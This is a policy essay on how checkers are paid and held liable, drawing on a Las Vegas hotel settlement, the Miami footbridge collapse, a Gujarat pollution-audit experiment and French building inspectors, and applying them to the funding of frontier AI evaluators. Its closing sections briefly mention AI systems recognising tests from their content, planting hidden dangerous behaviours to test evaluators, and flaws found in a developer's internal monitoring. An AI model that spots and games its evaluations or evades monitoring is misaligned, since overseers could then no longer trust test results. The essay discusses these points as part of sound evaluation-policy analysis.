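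The two sides announced a settlement in December 2014, on the day lawyers were due to open a trial that might have lasted a year. The terms were confidential, but both companies had to disclose some figures to their investors. MGM reported that CityCenter would receive a total of about $195 million for the Harmon defects, including about $85 million from earlier insurance settlements, according to ENR's *Substantial Payouts End Harmon Hotel Legal Battle in Las Vegas*. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *SEC filing* reports that Perini expected about $189.5 million net on its lien claims.

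Both figures can be true because they concern largely different work. The rest of CityCenter had opened in 2009, and the owners still owed Perini for building it. MGM put its own payments to Perini at about $153 million and described them as settling claims unrelated to the Harmon. The $195 million was compensation for the Harmon, and most of it apparently came from parties other than Perini:

| Source of the owner's money | Amount ($ million) |
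|---|---|
| Earlier insurance settlements | 85 |
| MGM | 20 |
| Perini, in cash | 11 |
| Others, not publicly itemised | 79 |
| Total | 195 |

The $79 million is the remainder after subtracting the other amounts from the total, assuming Perini's cash counts towards that total. Steel and concrete subcontractors also took part in the settlement, so they and their insurers probably supplied much of the remainder.

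CityCenter, the owner, recovered a little over half of the Harmon's write-off and estimated demolition cost. It had written off $279 million and estimated the demolition at $32 million, and it recovered about $175 million. That recovery excludes $20 million from MGM, which was hardly compensation because MGM owned half of CityCenter. The costs exclude legal fees and the income lost because the hotel never opened.

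Perini had hired the steel subcontractor, but its visible contribution was small. It paid the $11 million in cash and gave up a $2 million insurance bonus, together about 7 percent of the owner's total. It also collected nearly all of its reduced lien, though only after more than four years. CityCenter had bought insurance centrally for the project, including coverage for general liability and design errors. Such insurance helps an owner make sure of payment, but firms on site may then bear less of the cost of their own mistakes.

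The reported figures identify no payment from Converse, so what it paid, if anything, is unknown. It accepted a six-month ban on seeking new work in southern Nevada but could continue its existing jobs, a penalty the county's building chief called a "significant hit". The steel subcontractors also sued Converse, but the trial judge dismissed their main claims. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Engineering company gains more separation in court fight*, the Nevada Supreme Court then held that they had not shown enough evidence of fraud to make Converse's executives testify or produce documents. That left MGM, which had hired Converse, as the party best placed to make a claim. Pacific Coast Steel paid the state contractors' board $14,105 in fees and admitted no fault.

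### Price risk and hidden work

Neither case offers much evidence that price risk made anyone look harder for defects. Gilbane had a maximum price and a duty to find clashes in the drawings, but if Coghlin's account is right, the clash in the ceilings came to light only after work began. Perini was responsible for its subcontractor's steel, whether or not it had guaranteed a price, and it missed faults on 15 floors. The engineer who found them worked for a firm that neither built the tower nor held the trade contracts.

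Lawsuits are a skewed sample, however, because defects that managers catch early seldom reach court. Finding out whether managers at risk catch more defects would require defect records from many similar buildings, with agency management counted separately from other methods.

A price ceiling might also discourage a builder from looking for faults, since nobody can see the steel once the concrete is in place. The sawn-off bars at the Harmon show that someone hid a fault rather than report it. This may have had nothing to do with a price guarantee, since a crew on any kind of contract might want to avoid redoing work. Under a guaranteed price, a manager should be most tempted to leave a hidden fault alone once the budget has run out, because they can no longer charge the owner for rework.

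## Reviewers paid by the firm they check: a Florida bridge and an experiment in Gujarat

The Las Vegas inspectors who filed false reports worked for the owner, who stood to lose the building, but many checkers work for the firm they check. In Florida, a bridge designer chose the reviewer of its own design, and the bridge collapsed. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the checker.

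### Fixing the price of a review

Florida International University hired the contractor MCM to design and build a footbridge over an eight-lane road in Miami under a design-build contract. MCM hired FIGG Bridge Engineers to design the bridge. On 15 March 2018, before the bridge was finished, its 174-foot main span fell onto cars waiting at a red light, killing six people and injuring ten.

The Florida bridge had a single row of concrete supports down the middle instead of the usual truss design with a row along each side, so the failure of any one support could bring down the span. According to the NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), Florida's rules required an outside firm to verify such an unusual design, using its own software and methods. FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do this and had not included an outside reviewer in its price. In June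 2016, the state transport department, FDOT, told FIGG that it could not use its own office.

FIGG asked for bids on the review. Louis Berger, an engineering firm, bid $110,000, and two rivals bid $85,000 and $63,000. On 10 August Louis Berger warned FIGG that its quote was for a very thorough review and that a lower fee might mean "less effort/value". It also asked for a chance to make a final offer. The next day FIGG wrote that the work remained the same but the fee was now $61,000. Louis Berger agreed that day. It also cut its schedule from ten weeks to seven to meet FIGG's requirements. FIGG signed the contract with Louis Berger, and MCM later agreed to cover the cost.

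### The joints nobody checked

The span failed at its north end, where a sloping concrete support met the deck. The support pushed outwards as well as down, and the joint had to stop it from sliding off the end of the bridge. FIGG calculated a sliding force of just under 1 million pounds, including the usual safety factors. After the collapse, federal engineers calculated about 1.8 million.

FIGG also overestimated the joint's strength. Designers normally assume that a harmful load will be heavier than expected and a helpful one lighter. The weight pressing down on this joint was helpful because it increased the friction that resisted sliding, but FIGG calculated the joint's strength as if the weight would be heavier than expected.

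Louis Berger built its own computer model, but only of the finished bridge. It did not analyse the construction stages, although the contract's technical standards required this, and the main span fell during one of them, while standing alone. The firm also calculated the forces within the supports without checking whether the joints could withstand them. Its engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that "the budget and time to do this actually was not agreed upon". The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had narrowed the contract's scope.

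Failing to check the joints may have been the more serious omission. In one of FIGG's own models of the finished bridge, the force on the joint that failed was about 2 million pounds, but FIGG did not use that figure. A reviewer who checked the joint, even if only for the finished bridge, might therefore have seen that something was wrong.

FDOT's engineers had nearly identified the problem themselves. In June 2016 they told FIGG to pay particular attention to the sliding forces that would act at the joints while crews tightened the steel rods and cables inside the concrete. FIGG replied that its final design would verify the stresses at each step. FDOT also let FIGG submit its nearly complete plans for the span without the reviewer's paperwork.

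Louis Berger's engineer signed and sealed letters certifying that the plans met state and federal requirements, but the firm was not qualified to do so. Florida required at least three engineers, each with five years' experience designing complex concrete bridges. FDOT had rejected the firm's application in 2013 because its staff's records did not show that it met this requirement. FDOT's website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified, and Louis Berger cited the website when it assured FIGG of its qualification. FIGG did not obtain the official letter of approval, and FDOT did not check its own records.

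Cracks that appeared at the joint on 24 February, when workers removed the temporary supports, gave one more chance for a review. They grew to more than 40 times the width that engineers often accept, but FIGG repeatedly said that they were not a safety concern. On the morning of the collapse, it presented a plan to retighten steel rods in the cracked support. The firm inspecting the construction later said that it had asked for an outside review of the repairs before work began. The crew went ahead without one while the road was still open, and the span fell.

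ENR's *NTSB Vice Chairman Slams Design-Construction Team for Miami Bridge Collapse* reprints a statement by Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, who called Louis Berger's explanation about money "disingenuous and unconscionable". He also thought that every organisation on the project had excused itself by assuming that the designer must be right, an assumption that an independent review is supposed to guard against.

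### A $49,000 saving

The victims and their families received about $103 million, far more than MCM could pay on its own. CBS News' *FIU Bridge Collapse Victims To Share $103 Million Settlement* reports that a bankruptcy judge approved the sum as part of MCM's reorganisation plan. MCM's insurers had agreed to provide $42 million. According to Construction Dive, 23 companies, including MCM and FIGG, settled for amounts that are confidential. If the $103 million includes the insurers' money, about $61 million came from other sources, but FIGG's share of that is not public.

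Louis Berger had not joined the settlement when the judge approved it. The family of Brandon Brownfield, who died in his car, kept suing the firm for failing to catch the design errors. NBC 6's *Family of FIU Bridge Collapse Victim Settles Suit Against Engineering Firm* reports that a judge allowed the family to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Louis Berger settled soon afterwards, weeks before the trial. The sum is also confidential, so the public doesn't know how much the missed defect cost the firm.

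Louis Berger risked a good deal for a $61,000 fee but still did not check the joints, perhaps partly because bridges rarely fall. Suppose analysing the joints would have cost the firm $49,000, the amount it had given up in fees, and a collapse would have cost it $20 million. On money alone, the analysis was worth doing only if skipping it raised the chance of a collapse by more than about 1 in 400. A reviewer who trusted an experienced designer could easily have thought the added risk was smaller.

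### Florida's new review rules

The NTSB recommended that reviewers of complex bridges check the forces at every joint, and that they produce their letter of qualification before certifying a design. It thought that requiring the joint checks and using a qualified reviewer might have prevented the collapse. In July 2019 Florida passed a law requiring FDOT to review the plans for any transport project on, under or over its land, whoever pays for it.

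FDOT has since tightened its procedures. Its guidance to bridge owners (FDOT, 2024) requires an independent reviewer's certificate when the plans are 90 percent complete and again when they are finished. It also extends to footbridges the rule that only pre-approved firms may submit designs. FDOT's *Welcome to Structures Plans Review* lists the review of all local-agency projects with complex structures among the office's duties.

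These changes make it harder to sell an incomplete review, and they add a checker that the designer does not pay. But none of the NTSB's recommendations concerned who should hire the outside reviewer, so designers may still be able to negotiate the fee. The accident does not show how much that matters, because Louis Berger might have skipped the joints for any client who offered $61,000 and seven weeks. To find out whether it matters who pays, someone would have to change who pays some checkers and not others.

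### Paying less than the cost of an audit

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required the plants with the most potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

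The scheme barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's licence. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

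The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years and left the others under the existing rules.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | A common pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
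| Repeat checks | None announced | Engineering colleges retake 20 percent of readings on surprise visits |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

The colleges sampled the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor. The researchers compared each auditor's readings with the colleges' to set the second year's pay. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

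The higher fee did not make honest auditing especially profitable. An auditor who had previously taken no readings earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit but had to spend about 26,000 more to do the work.

### False reports fell by 80 percent

To measure the auditors' honesty under the ordinary system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the unreformed plants. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent were over it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would look less suspicious than very low ones.

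Across all the pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, but a suspicious number of readings still fell just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come simply from better firms volunteering for the reformed system.

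About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at the reformed plants than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

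The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. This matches how the regulator enforced the limit. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where plants exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where they were just above it. Plants seem to have responded to honest reports mainly when they expected a severe penalty.

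Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial could not show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, the common pool and the repeat checks together and had too few plants to test each one separately. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. Plants could still shop for a lenient auditor if the only change were a flat fee from a pool, and auditors who were paid more but not checked might keep the extra money without doing better work.

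There are some hints about the effects of individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the others, just when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the bonus began at every reformed plant at once, so something else that changed at those plants at the same time might explain the jump. The evidence for the repeat checks is weaker. Under the ordinary system, audit firms reported more accurately when the colleges had recently visited one of their clients.

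The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### Assigned evaluators and a common pool

The Gujarat auditors became more honest even though they did not pay for any of the harm pollution caused. Under the second year's rules, an inaccurate auditor lost at most 17,500 rupees (about $350) per audit and perhaps some future work. Louis Berger had far more to lose and still certified a design it had not fully checked. The cases are too different to compare directly, but the timing of the penalties may help explain the contrast. A repeat check in Gujarat could expose a false reading within weeks, while a bridge reviewer might reasonably expect that nobody would look at its work again.

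The worst harms from AI could far exceed what any evaluator could pay. If evaluators would report honestly only if they had to bear those losses, outside evaluation would be unlikely to last. The trial suggests that a modest penalty can make reporting much more honest if someone regularly checks the work.

In an AI version, developers might pay into a common fund, and an independent body would assign an evaluator to each new system at a fee that covers thorough work. Another evaluator would repeat a random share of the tests, and evaluators whose results held up would earn more. This would stop a developer from lowering the fee while asking for the same review, as FIGG did.

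The fund would not remove evaluators' reason to please the developer if the developer still decided how much access to give, so assigned evaluators would also need a right to see the system. Random assignment works best when there are many interchangeable checkers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, all trained to take the same measurements. An AI evaluator that specialises in biological weapons can't simply take over a test for scheming, so the independent body might have to choose at random among the few evaluators qualified for each hazard. It might also keep them in place for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books.

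### A pollution reading and a judgement about AI

The repeat checks are harder to copy in AI evaluation. Water from the same pipe gives roughly comparable readings ten days apart, and the law sets pollution limits. But two good evaluators may disagree about whether an AI system could help someone build a weapon, because one found a better way to draw out the system's abilities. Their disagreement would not show that the other evaluator had been dishonest or even careless.

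If accuracy meant agreeing with a second evaluator, paying for it would give evaluators a reason to run the same familiar tests and avoid unusual ones that might reveal something new. Agreement would also prove little if both evaluators missed the same defects. In Boston, for example, a second firm that also pulled on the tunnel anchors for two minutes would probably have agreed with the first.

Plant operators in Gujarat knew the audit dates in advance and could run their filters on those days, which is one reason to make repeat checks unannounced. Unannounced checks would not help if an AI system could recognise a test from its content.

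Still, repeat checks could establish whether an evaluator had done the work it claimed. Many of the Gujarat auditors apparently reported measurements they had not taken, and Louis Berger certified a review that left out the joints. After the collapse, the NTSB obtained the output files from the firm's computer model and confirmed the omission. Anyone with those files and the right expertise could have done the same before construction began. An independent body could inspect an AI evaluator's test records in the same way, without deciding whether its conclusions were right.

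The body could also test evaluators by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. For AI, the body might train a hidden dangerous behaviour into a copy of a system and see whether the evaluator finds it. The right answer would then be known, which is often not the case in ordinary AI evaluations. However, an evaluator that is good at finding planted faults may not be as good at finding natural ones.

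## French building inspectors with ten-year liability

The auditors in Gujarat could lose part of their fee for an inaccurate reading but owed nothing for the pollution itself. In France, the firm that checks a building (the *contrôleur technique*, or "inspector") is liable for far more. It advises the owner, like an agency manager with a narrower job, and may not design or build. Yet for ten years after handover it is liable for serious defects in the parts of the building it agreed to check, and the owner does not have to prove it was careless.

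### A new client and a new liability

Inspection firms have worked in France since 1929. Until 1978 the builder usually hired them, but they served the builder's insurer. They told the insurer whether a project's risks were normal, and a bad report could lead it to raise the premium or refuse cover. Courts seldom made inspectors pay for defects, reasoning that they had worked only for the insurer's benefit. This history comes from a 2004 government review in the archive of IGEDD, the environment ministry's inspectorate.

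The law of 4 January 1978 is called the Spinetta law after the engineer who chaired the commission behind it. It made the owner the inspector's client, so the owner now chooses and pays the firm that checks the work. It also gave inspectors the ten-year liability that architects and builders already had.

The rules for inspectors are now in articles L.125-1 to L.125-6 of the construction and housing code. *Ordonnance no 2020-71 du 29 janvier 2020* (Journal officiel, 2020) contains the renumbered text. Older judgments cite L.111-23 and the articles after it. The new numbers were still in use in May 2026, when *Le contrôle technique des constructions* (Bernardin-Ezran, 2026) described the system from inside Bureau Veritas, one of the largest inspection firms.

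Under article L.125-3, an inspector needs state approval, which depends on its qualifications and professional integrity. It may not do design or construction work, or investigate damage for a court or an insurer. The commission that advises the minister on approvals has added a rule that no builder may own more than 5 percent of an inspection firm. The Big Dig consultant, which also did design work, could not have been an inspector under these rules.

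Approval is temporary, and the Ministère de l'Écologie's *Liste des contrôleurs techniques agréés au 18 février 2026* (2026) includes approvals lasting from two to four years. In 2004, however, approval involved little scrutiny. The state paid the commission's examiners too little for them to visit building sites, so they read a file and the commission then interviewed the head of the firm. Five of the 38 approved inspectors had more than 90 percent of the revenue.

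The pressure to keep fees low that weakened the review of the Florida bridge remains when the owner pays. Agence Qualité Construction's *L'intervention du contrôleur technique* (2022), a leaflet for owners, warns that too few hours or too low a daily rate can harm the inspector's work. Still, even an owner that plans to sell has a reason to want defects found, because a developer that sells flats it has built owes the buyers the same ten-year guarantee.

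### What the inspector checks

The law requires an inspector for all but the smallest buildings open to the public, and for buildings whose top floor is more than 28 metres above the ground. It also requires one for some buildings in earthquake and cyclone zones, and for technically difficult buildings, such as those with a cantilever of more than 20 metres. For other projects, the owner's insurer often insists on an inspector. By 2004 almost every new block of flats or offices had one.

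The owner buys a set of standard "missions". Mission L covers the solidity of the foundations, frame, walls and roof, and of equipment that forms part of them. Mission S covers people's safety in the finished building, including fire safety. Where inspection is compulsory, the owner must buy both, plus a check on disabled access and, in some places, a check on earthquake or cyclone resistance. Optional missions include sound insulation, heating performance and the stability of neighbouring buildings.

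The inspector starts with a risk analysis to decide what to check, and does not examine everything. It reviews the design, visits the site, and makes sure that the builders are carrying out their own checks. Its opinion on each point is favourable, unfavourable or "suspended", meaning it lacks the information to decide. The inspector cannot stop the work. The owner must make sure someone acts on a bad opinion, and the inspector's final report lists any that nobody acted on.

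### Presumed liable, within the mission

Article 1792 of the civil code makes everyone who contracts with the owner to help create a building liable for damage that threatens its solidity or makes it unfit for its purpose. The liability lasts ten years from the owner's acceptance of the work. Even a firm that worked carefully is liable unless it proves an outside cause, such as a natural disaster, or that the owner knowingly accepted the risk. In a text published by the Sénat, the bill's drafters hoped that this presumption of liability would end interminable arguments about fault.

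Article L.125-2 applies the presumption to an inspector, but only "within the limits of the mission entrusted to it by the owner" (in translation). If the rotting wall from the first example stood in Lyon and the inspector had mission L, the owner would have a claim against the inspector without showing that anyone could have seen the bad waterproofing. If the flats were instead too noisy to live in, an inspector with only missions L and S could reply that sound insulation was not part of its job.

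Inspection firms do not describe their work as a guarantee. According to Bernardin-Ezran's slides, the inspector must make a proper effort but is not obliged to achieve a result, and its checks are never exhaustive. This description fits the contract better than it fits the ten-year rule. In 1999 a Paris court held an inspector liable despite finding no fault in the inspector's work.

The mission is also limited in time. The general terms of SOCOTEC (2026), another large inspection firm, exclude the loads on a structure during temporary stages of construction, and the ten-year liability begins only at acceptance. The Florida footbridge fell during a temporary stage, before acceptance, so an inspector subject to this rule and these terms would probably have owed nothing under the ten-year guarantee.

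### Two layers of insurance

Before the 1978 law, insurers took about two and a half years to settle the fastest quarter of claims under ten-year liability, and 20 years or more to settle the slowest, according to *Rapport sur l'assurance construction* (Dumas, Bryas and colleagues, 2006), a review that two ministers commissioned. A right to sue is worth little if it takes a decade to use, so the law required two kinds of insurance.

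The owner buys the first policy, damage insurance, before work starts. If serious damage appears, this insurer pays for the repair without waiting to find out who was at fault. It must decide within 60 days whether the policy covers the damage, and further deadlines apply to its offer and payment. The policy normally takes effect a year after acceptance, because the builders must fix faults themselves during the first year.

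Builders, designers and inspectors buy the second kind of insurance, which covers their own ten-year liability. Working without it is a criminal offence. If insurers refuse to cover a firm, the firm can ask a public pricing bureau to set a premium at which an insurer must cover it.

After paying the owner, the damage insurer takes over the owner's legal rights and claims the money back from the firms responsible, usually through their insurers. Since 1983 the insurers have handled much of this recovery under an agreement among themselves. Settling who is to blame is still slow, but the owner does not have to wait for it.

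Public bodies do not have to buy damage insurance, and neither do large companies building anything other than housing, according to the insurance code as reproduced on French Business Law, a law firm's site. People who build their own house must buy it, but in 2006 they seldom did, mainly because of the price. Since 2005 the compulsory insurance has also excluded roads and other transport infrastructure, so it would not cover a French project like the Big Dig.

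### A 10 percent share and the whole bill

Several firms are usually liable for the same damage. The court assigns each firm a percentage of the liability, which determines what they owe one another. But the owner, or the damage insurer in its place, can collect the full amount from any of them. The firm that pays must then try to recover the other firms' shares, and it bears the loss if they can't pay.

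In January 2000, a Paris court divided the blame for a defect among a concrete supplier, the structural contractor and SOCOTEC. IGEDD's review gives their percentage shares but not the amount, so the sums below assume a repair costing €1 million.

| Party | Share of blame | Share of €1 million | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete supplier, bankrupt and uninsured | 85% | €850,000 | €0 |
| Structural contractor, uninsured for this kind of work | 5% | €50,000 | €0 |
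| SOCOTEC and its insurer | 10% | €100,000 | €1,000,000 |

Because the supplier could not pay damages, SOCOTEC and its insurer paid ten times the inspector's share. In other cases, the inspector paid more because of gaps in the contractor's insurance. In Châteauroux, a contractor insured for outdoor swimming pools had built an indoor one, and the inspector had to pay for all the damage. In Grenoble, an inspector with 5 percent of the blame paid all the consequential losses, meaning those beyond the physical damage, because the contractor had no cover for them.

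These examples are probably not typical, because the review took most of its facts from a 2001 study that a law professor wrote for the inspectors' trade body, which had an incentive to look for bad outcomes. The examples still show that the system could make an inspector liable in place of firms that had gone bankrupt. The commission that prepared the 1978 law had wanted the inspector's liability to rank behind everyone else's, but the law contained only the phrase about the limits of the mission.

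The government partly fixed this in June 2005. *Ordonnance n° 2005-658 du 8 juin 2005* (2005), in a copy held by the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP), contains what is now the second paragraph of article L.125-2. It limits what an inspector owes the builders ("vis-à-vis des constructeurs") to the inspector's own share of responsibility within its contractual missions.

Suppose the contractor in the Paris case had managed to pay the owner the full €1 million. Under the 2005 rule, it could recover no more than €100,000 from SOCOTEC and would have to cover the bankrupt supplier's €850,000 alone. But the new sentence does not mention the owner, so if the owner or its insurer claimed against SOCOTEC first, the inspector could apparently still have to pay the full amount. The reform protects inspectors from claims by other builders but gives them much less protection against the bankruptcies that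 caused the problem.

### Caps tied to the fee

French inspectors have tried to tie their liability to their fee, as the Big Dig consultant's contract did. The inspection firm Qualiconsult had a clause that capped what an owner could recover based on the fee it had paid. In February 2016 the Cour de cassation (2016), France's highest civil court, upheld a decision that the clause was void. It reasoned that the cap contradicted the inspector's essential obligation because it limited what the firm would pay however serious its mistakes were.

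The case was about ordinary contractual liability. The law treats any clause that reduces ten-year liability as if it did not exist, so the question hardly arises there. DGCCRF (2019), the consumer protection authority, tells householders that the guarantee is mandatory.

The 2016 ruling rests on consumer law, which may limit its scope. The owner was a property developer, but according to an extract in the law journal Recueil Dalloz, the court treated it as a non-professional because its business was property and not construction. A state agency with its own engineers might not qualify as a non-professional.

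French courts accept some limits on liability. A digest from a regional Cour d'appel (2021) describes a 2014 decision about an architect whose contract excluded liability for damage that other firms had caused. The court found the clause valid in an ordinary contract claim because the architect still had to pay for all of its own mistakes. The clause would not have been valid under article 1792. It seems sensible to let any adviser, including a checker, exclude liability for other firms' failures if it stays fully liable for its own.

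### Higher bills for inspectors and weaker incentives for builders

In the early years of the law, courts rarely made an inspector pay more than 5 percent of a claim. By 2004 the share was often 10 percent and sometimes 20, according to IGEDD. IGEDD found no sign that inspectors had taken on more work or made worse mistakes, and attributed the increase to the courts. But it again relied on the inspectors' own study, so another explanation, such as courts expecting more of inspectors as the profession matured, deserves some weight.

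Premiums rose as well. One inspector who worked alone reported that his had risen 25-fold in a year, to about the size of his revenue. The review called this case exceptional. Its larger concern was that inspectors' premiums partly reflected other firms' lack of insurance. If an inspector pays more because concrete suppliers go bankrupt, it can't tell from the increase how well it inspects.

Dumas and colleagues found that damage insurers, trying to keep their costs down, recovered only a small part of what they could have claimed from the builders responsible. Much of the damage therefore never entered a builder's claims record or raised its premium. A builder might earn money by repairing its own bad work. Dumas and colleagues recommended that owners go to the builder first and to the insurer only if the builder failed to act.

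The system probably does encourage care in one way, because courts spared an inspector when the owner or the builders had ignored its advice. An inspector that suspects a problem therefore has a strong reason to put it in writing. The Big Dig consultant had less reason to do so when the anchors slipped. But the rule could also lead inspectors to write so many warnings that an owner may miss the important one.

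### No figures on defects

None of this establishes whether French buildings have fewer defects because inspectors are liable for them. The two official reviews, both now about 20 years old, do not agree on the trend. IGEDD's review described a decline in construction quality and cited visits to 16 sites, where officials had found a "very worrying" gap between the earthquake rules and what builders were doing. Two years later, Dumas and colleagues thought that claims were not rising, but added that the data were poor.

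The effect of inspection could be tested by comparing similar buildings just above and just below the 28-metre threshold, if enough of the lower ones had no inspector. Comparing all inspected and uninspected buildings would be less reliable, because owners hire inspectors mainly for large or difficult projects. Dumas and colleagues, who compared France with about 20 other countries, found that the French system was among the most protective of owners but more expensive than systems abroad. They called for better databases and studies of sampled claims.

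*Ordonnance no 2022-1076 du 29 juillet 2022* (Journal officiel, 2022) also lets government officials visit a building during the work and for six years afterwards, and send an approved inspector with no ties to the project. Like the repeat checks in Gujarat, this adds a checker the owner did not choose.

### Why insurers could cover the risk

Inspectors compare a beam or a fire door with detailed, published technical codes, so a court can later decide what the building should have been like. When a design uses a product or method outside the recognised codes, the builder has to justify it separately, often with tests. Most of an AI evaluator's work involves cases like this, which no recognised code covers.

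The defined mission limits the inspector's liability, and an AI evaluator could copy this arrangement fairly easily. It might accept liability only for a stated set of tests on one version of a model. But a narrower mission leaves more hazards unchecked. French inspectors are supposed to warn the owner about major hazards they know of outside their mission, and an evaluator could accept the same duty.

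The French scheme's limited losses are harder to reproduce in AI evaluation. The compulsory insurance covers repairs to the building but not injuries, lost income or damage to furniture. Insurers can therefore estimate the worst case from the construction cost before work begins. Because the law requires every builder to buy cover, insurers can also spread losses over many projects.

Even so, Dumas and colleagues found that builders' insurance on large sites often fell short of their legal liability, partly because reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, would not take on more. They proposed capping the compulsory liability cover for non-housing projects above €30 million. A serious AI accident could cost far more than €30 million, and there would be no construction budget from which to estimate the likely maximum.

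## Frontier AI evaluators today: who pays them and what they risk

French law makes building inspectors liable for ten years and requires them to insure that liability. Outside evaluators of AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI generally negotiate their terms with the developer. Some charge no fee, so developers can't bargain it down as FIGG did in Florida. But these evaluators still need access to the developer's models, and they may also want free computing or more work.

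### Donations, free tokens and investors

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its funding comes mainly from donations by individuals and foundations, such as The Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. The UK's AI Security Institute also supports it, and it earns a little from advising the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, but they give it a significant number of free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell use of their models.

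METR has tightened its rules on donors. Its founder, posting on a forum as elizabethbarnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. The founder also listed free access to models as a conflicting incentive for METR, since several developers provided it even when METR was not evaluating anything for them.

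In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) thinks that METR is not financially independent of Anthropic, because tokens are the main product AI companies sell and Gyges estimates that the tokens METR receives are worth millions of dollars. The objection is reasonable, but access to unreleased models is probably a bigger problem than money. METR could ask donors for more money to buy tokens, but donors can't give it that access.

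Apollo Research's income is harder to trace. It recuses staff from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest, but this rule does not cover Apollo's own conflicts. Apollo does joint research with OpenAI and offers a monitoring product called Watcher. If developers buy it, Apollo is selling to companies it also assesses.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, has investors instead of donors. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025 (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*), and OpenAI named it as one of its outside assessors in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire said no.

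Epoch AI, which builds benchmarks (standard tests) for AI models, relies mainly on donors. In October 2026 it received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders, according to Gyges, are investors in Anthropic.

Good tests can also be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes an evaluator who wanted to test whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, his team would have had to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. One developer dismissed the concern and told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

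### What a missed danger would cost them

None of these organisations appears to have promised to pay for a danger it misses. What each would probably lose depends on where its money comes from:

| Organisation | Known sources of money | Likely losses after a missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, a small European contract | Reputation, then donors |
| Apollo Research | Unclear | Reputation, future assessments, possibly customers |
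| Goodfire | Investors, including Anthropic | Reputation, future assessments, some of the company's value |
| Epoch AI | Mainly donations | Reputation, then donors |

METR and Apollo have publicly described terms for access, redaction and publication, but not for damages. Their contracts may still cap liability, as the Big Dig consultant's did. If a contract doesn't address liability, someone harmed by an AI system could try to sue the evaluator for negligence, perhaps arguing that the evaluator had superior knowledge. The suit would be hard to win because nobody has settled what a competent AI evaluation includes. Even a plaintiff who won might struggle to collect. METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, and a nonprofit of that size could not pay a claim for, say, $1 billion, so victims would do better to sue the developer.

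The main penalty for missing a danger is damage to the evaluator's reputation, which happens only if people learn that the evaluator could have found it. Reporting an unwelcome finding may be riskier, because the developer sees it at once and can decide not to renew the evaluator's access. Evaluators therefore have an incentive to understate problems, although there is little sign that METR has done so, and its reviews of Anthropic are fairly blunt.

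### From short visits to employee-like access

Early in 2026, outside evaluators worked inside AI companies only for short periods. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a one-month pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the AI agents these companies use internally.

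Some failures are hard for outside evaluators to see. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in their coverage that lasted eleven months, until April 2026. An evaluator who tested only the public version would probably have found the filters working.

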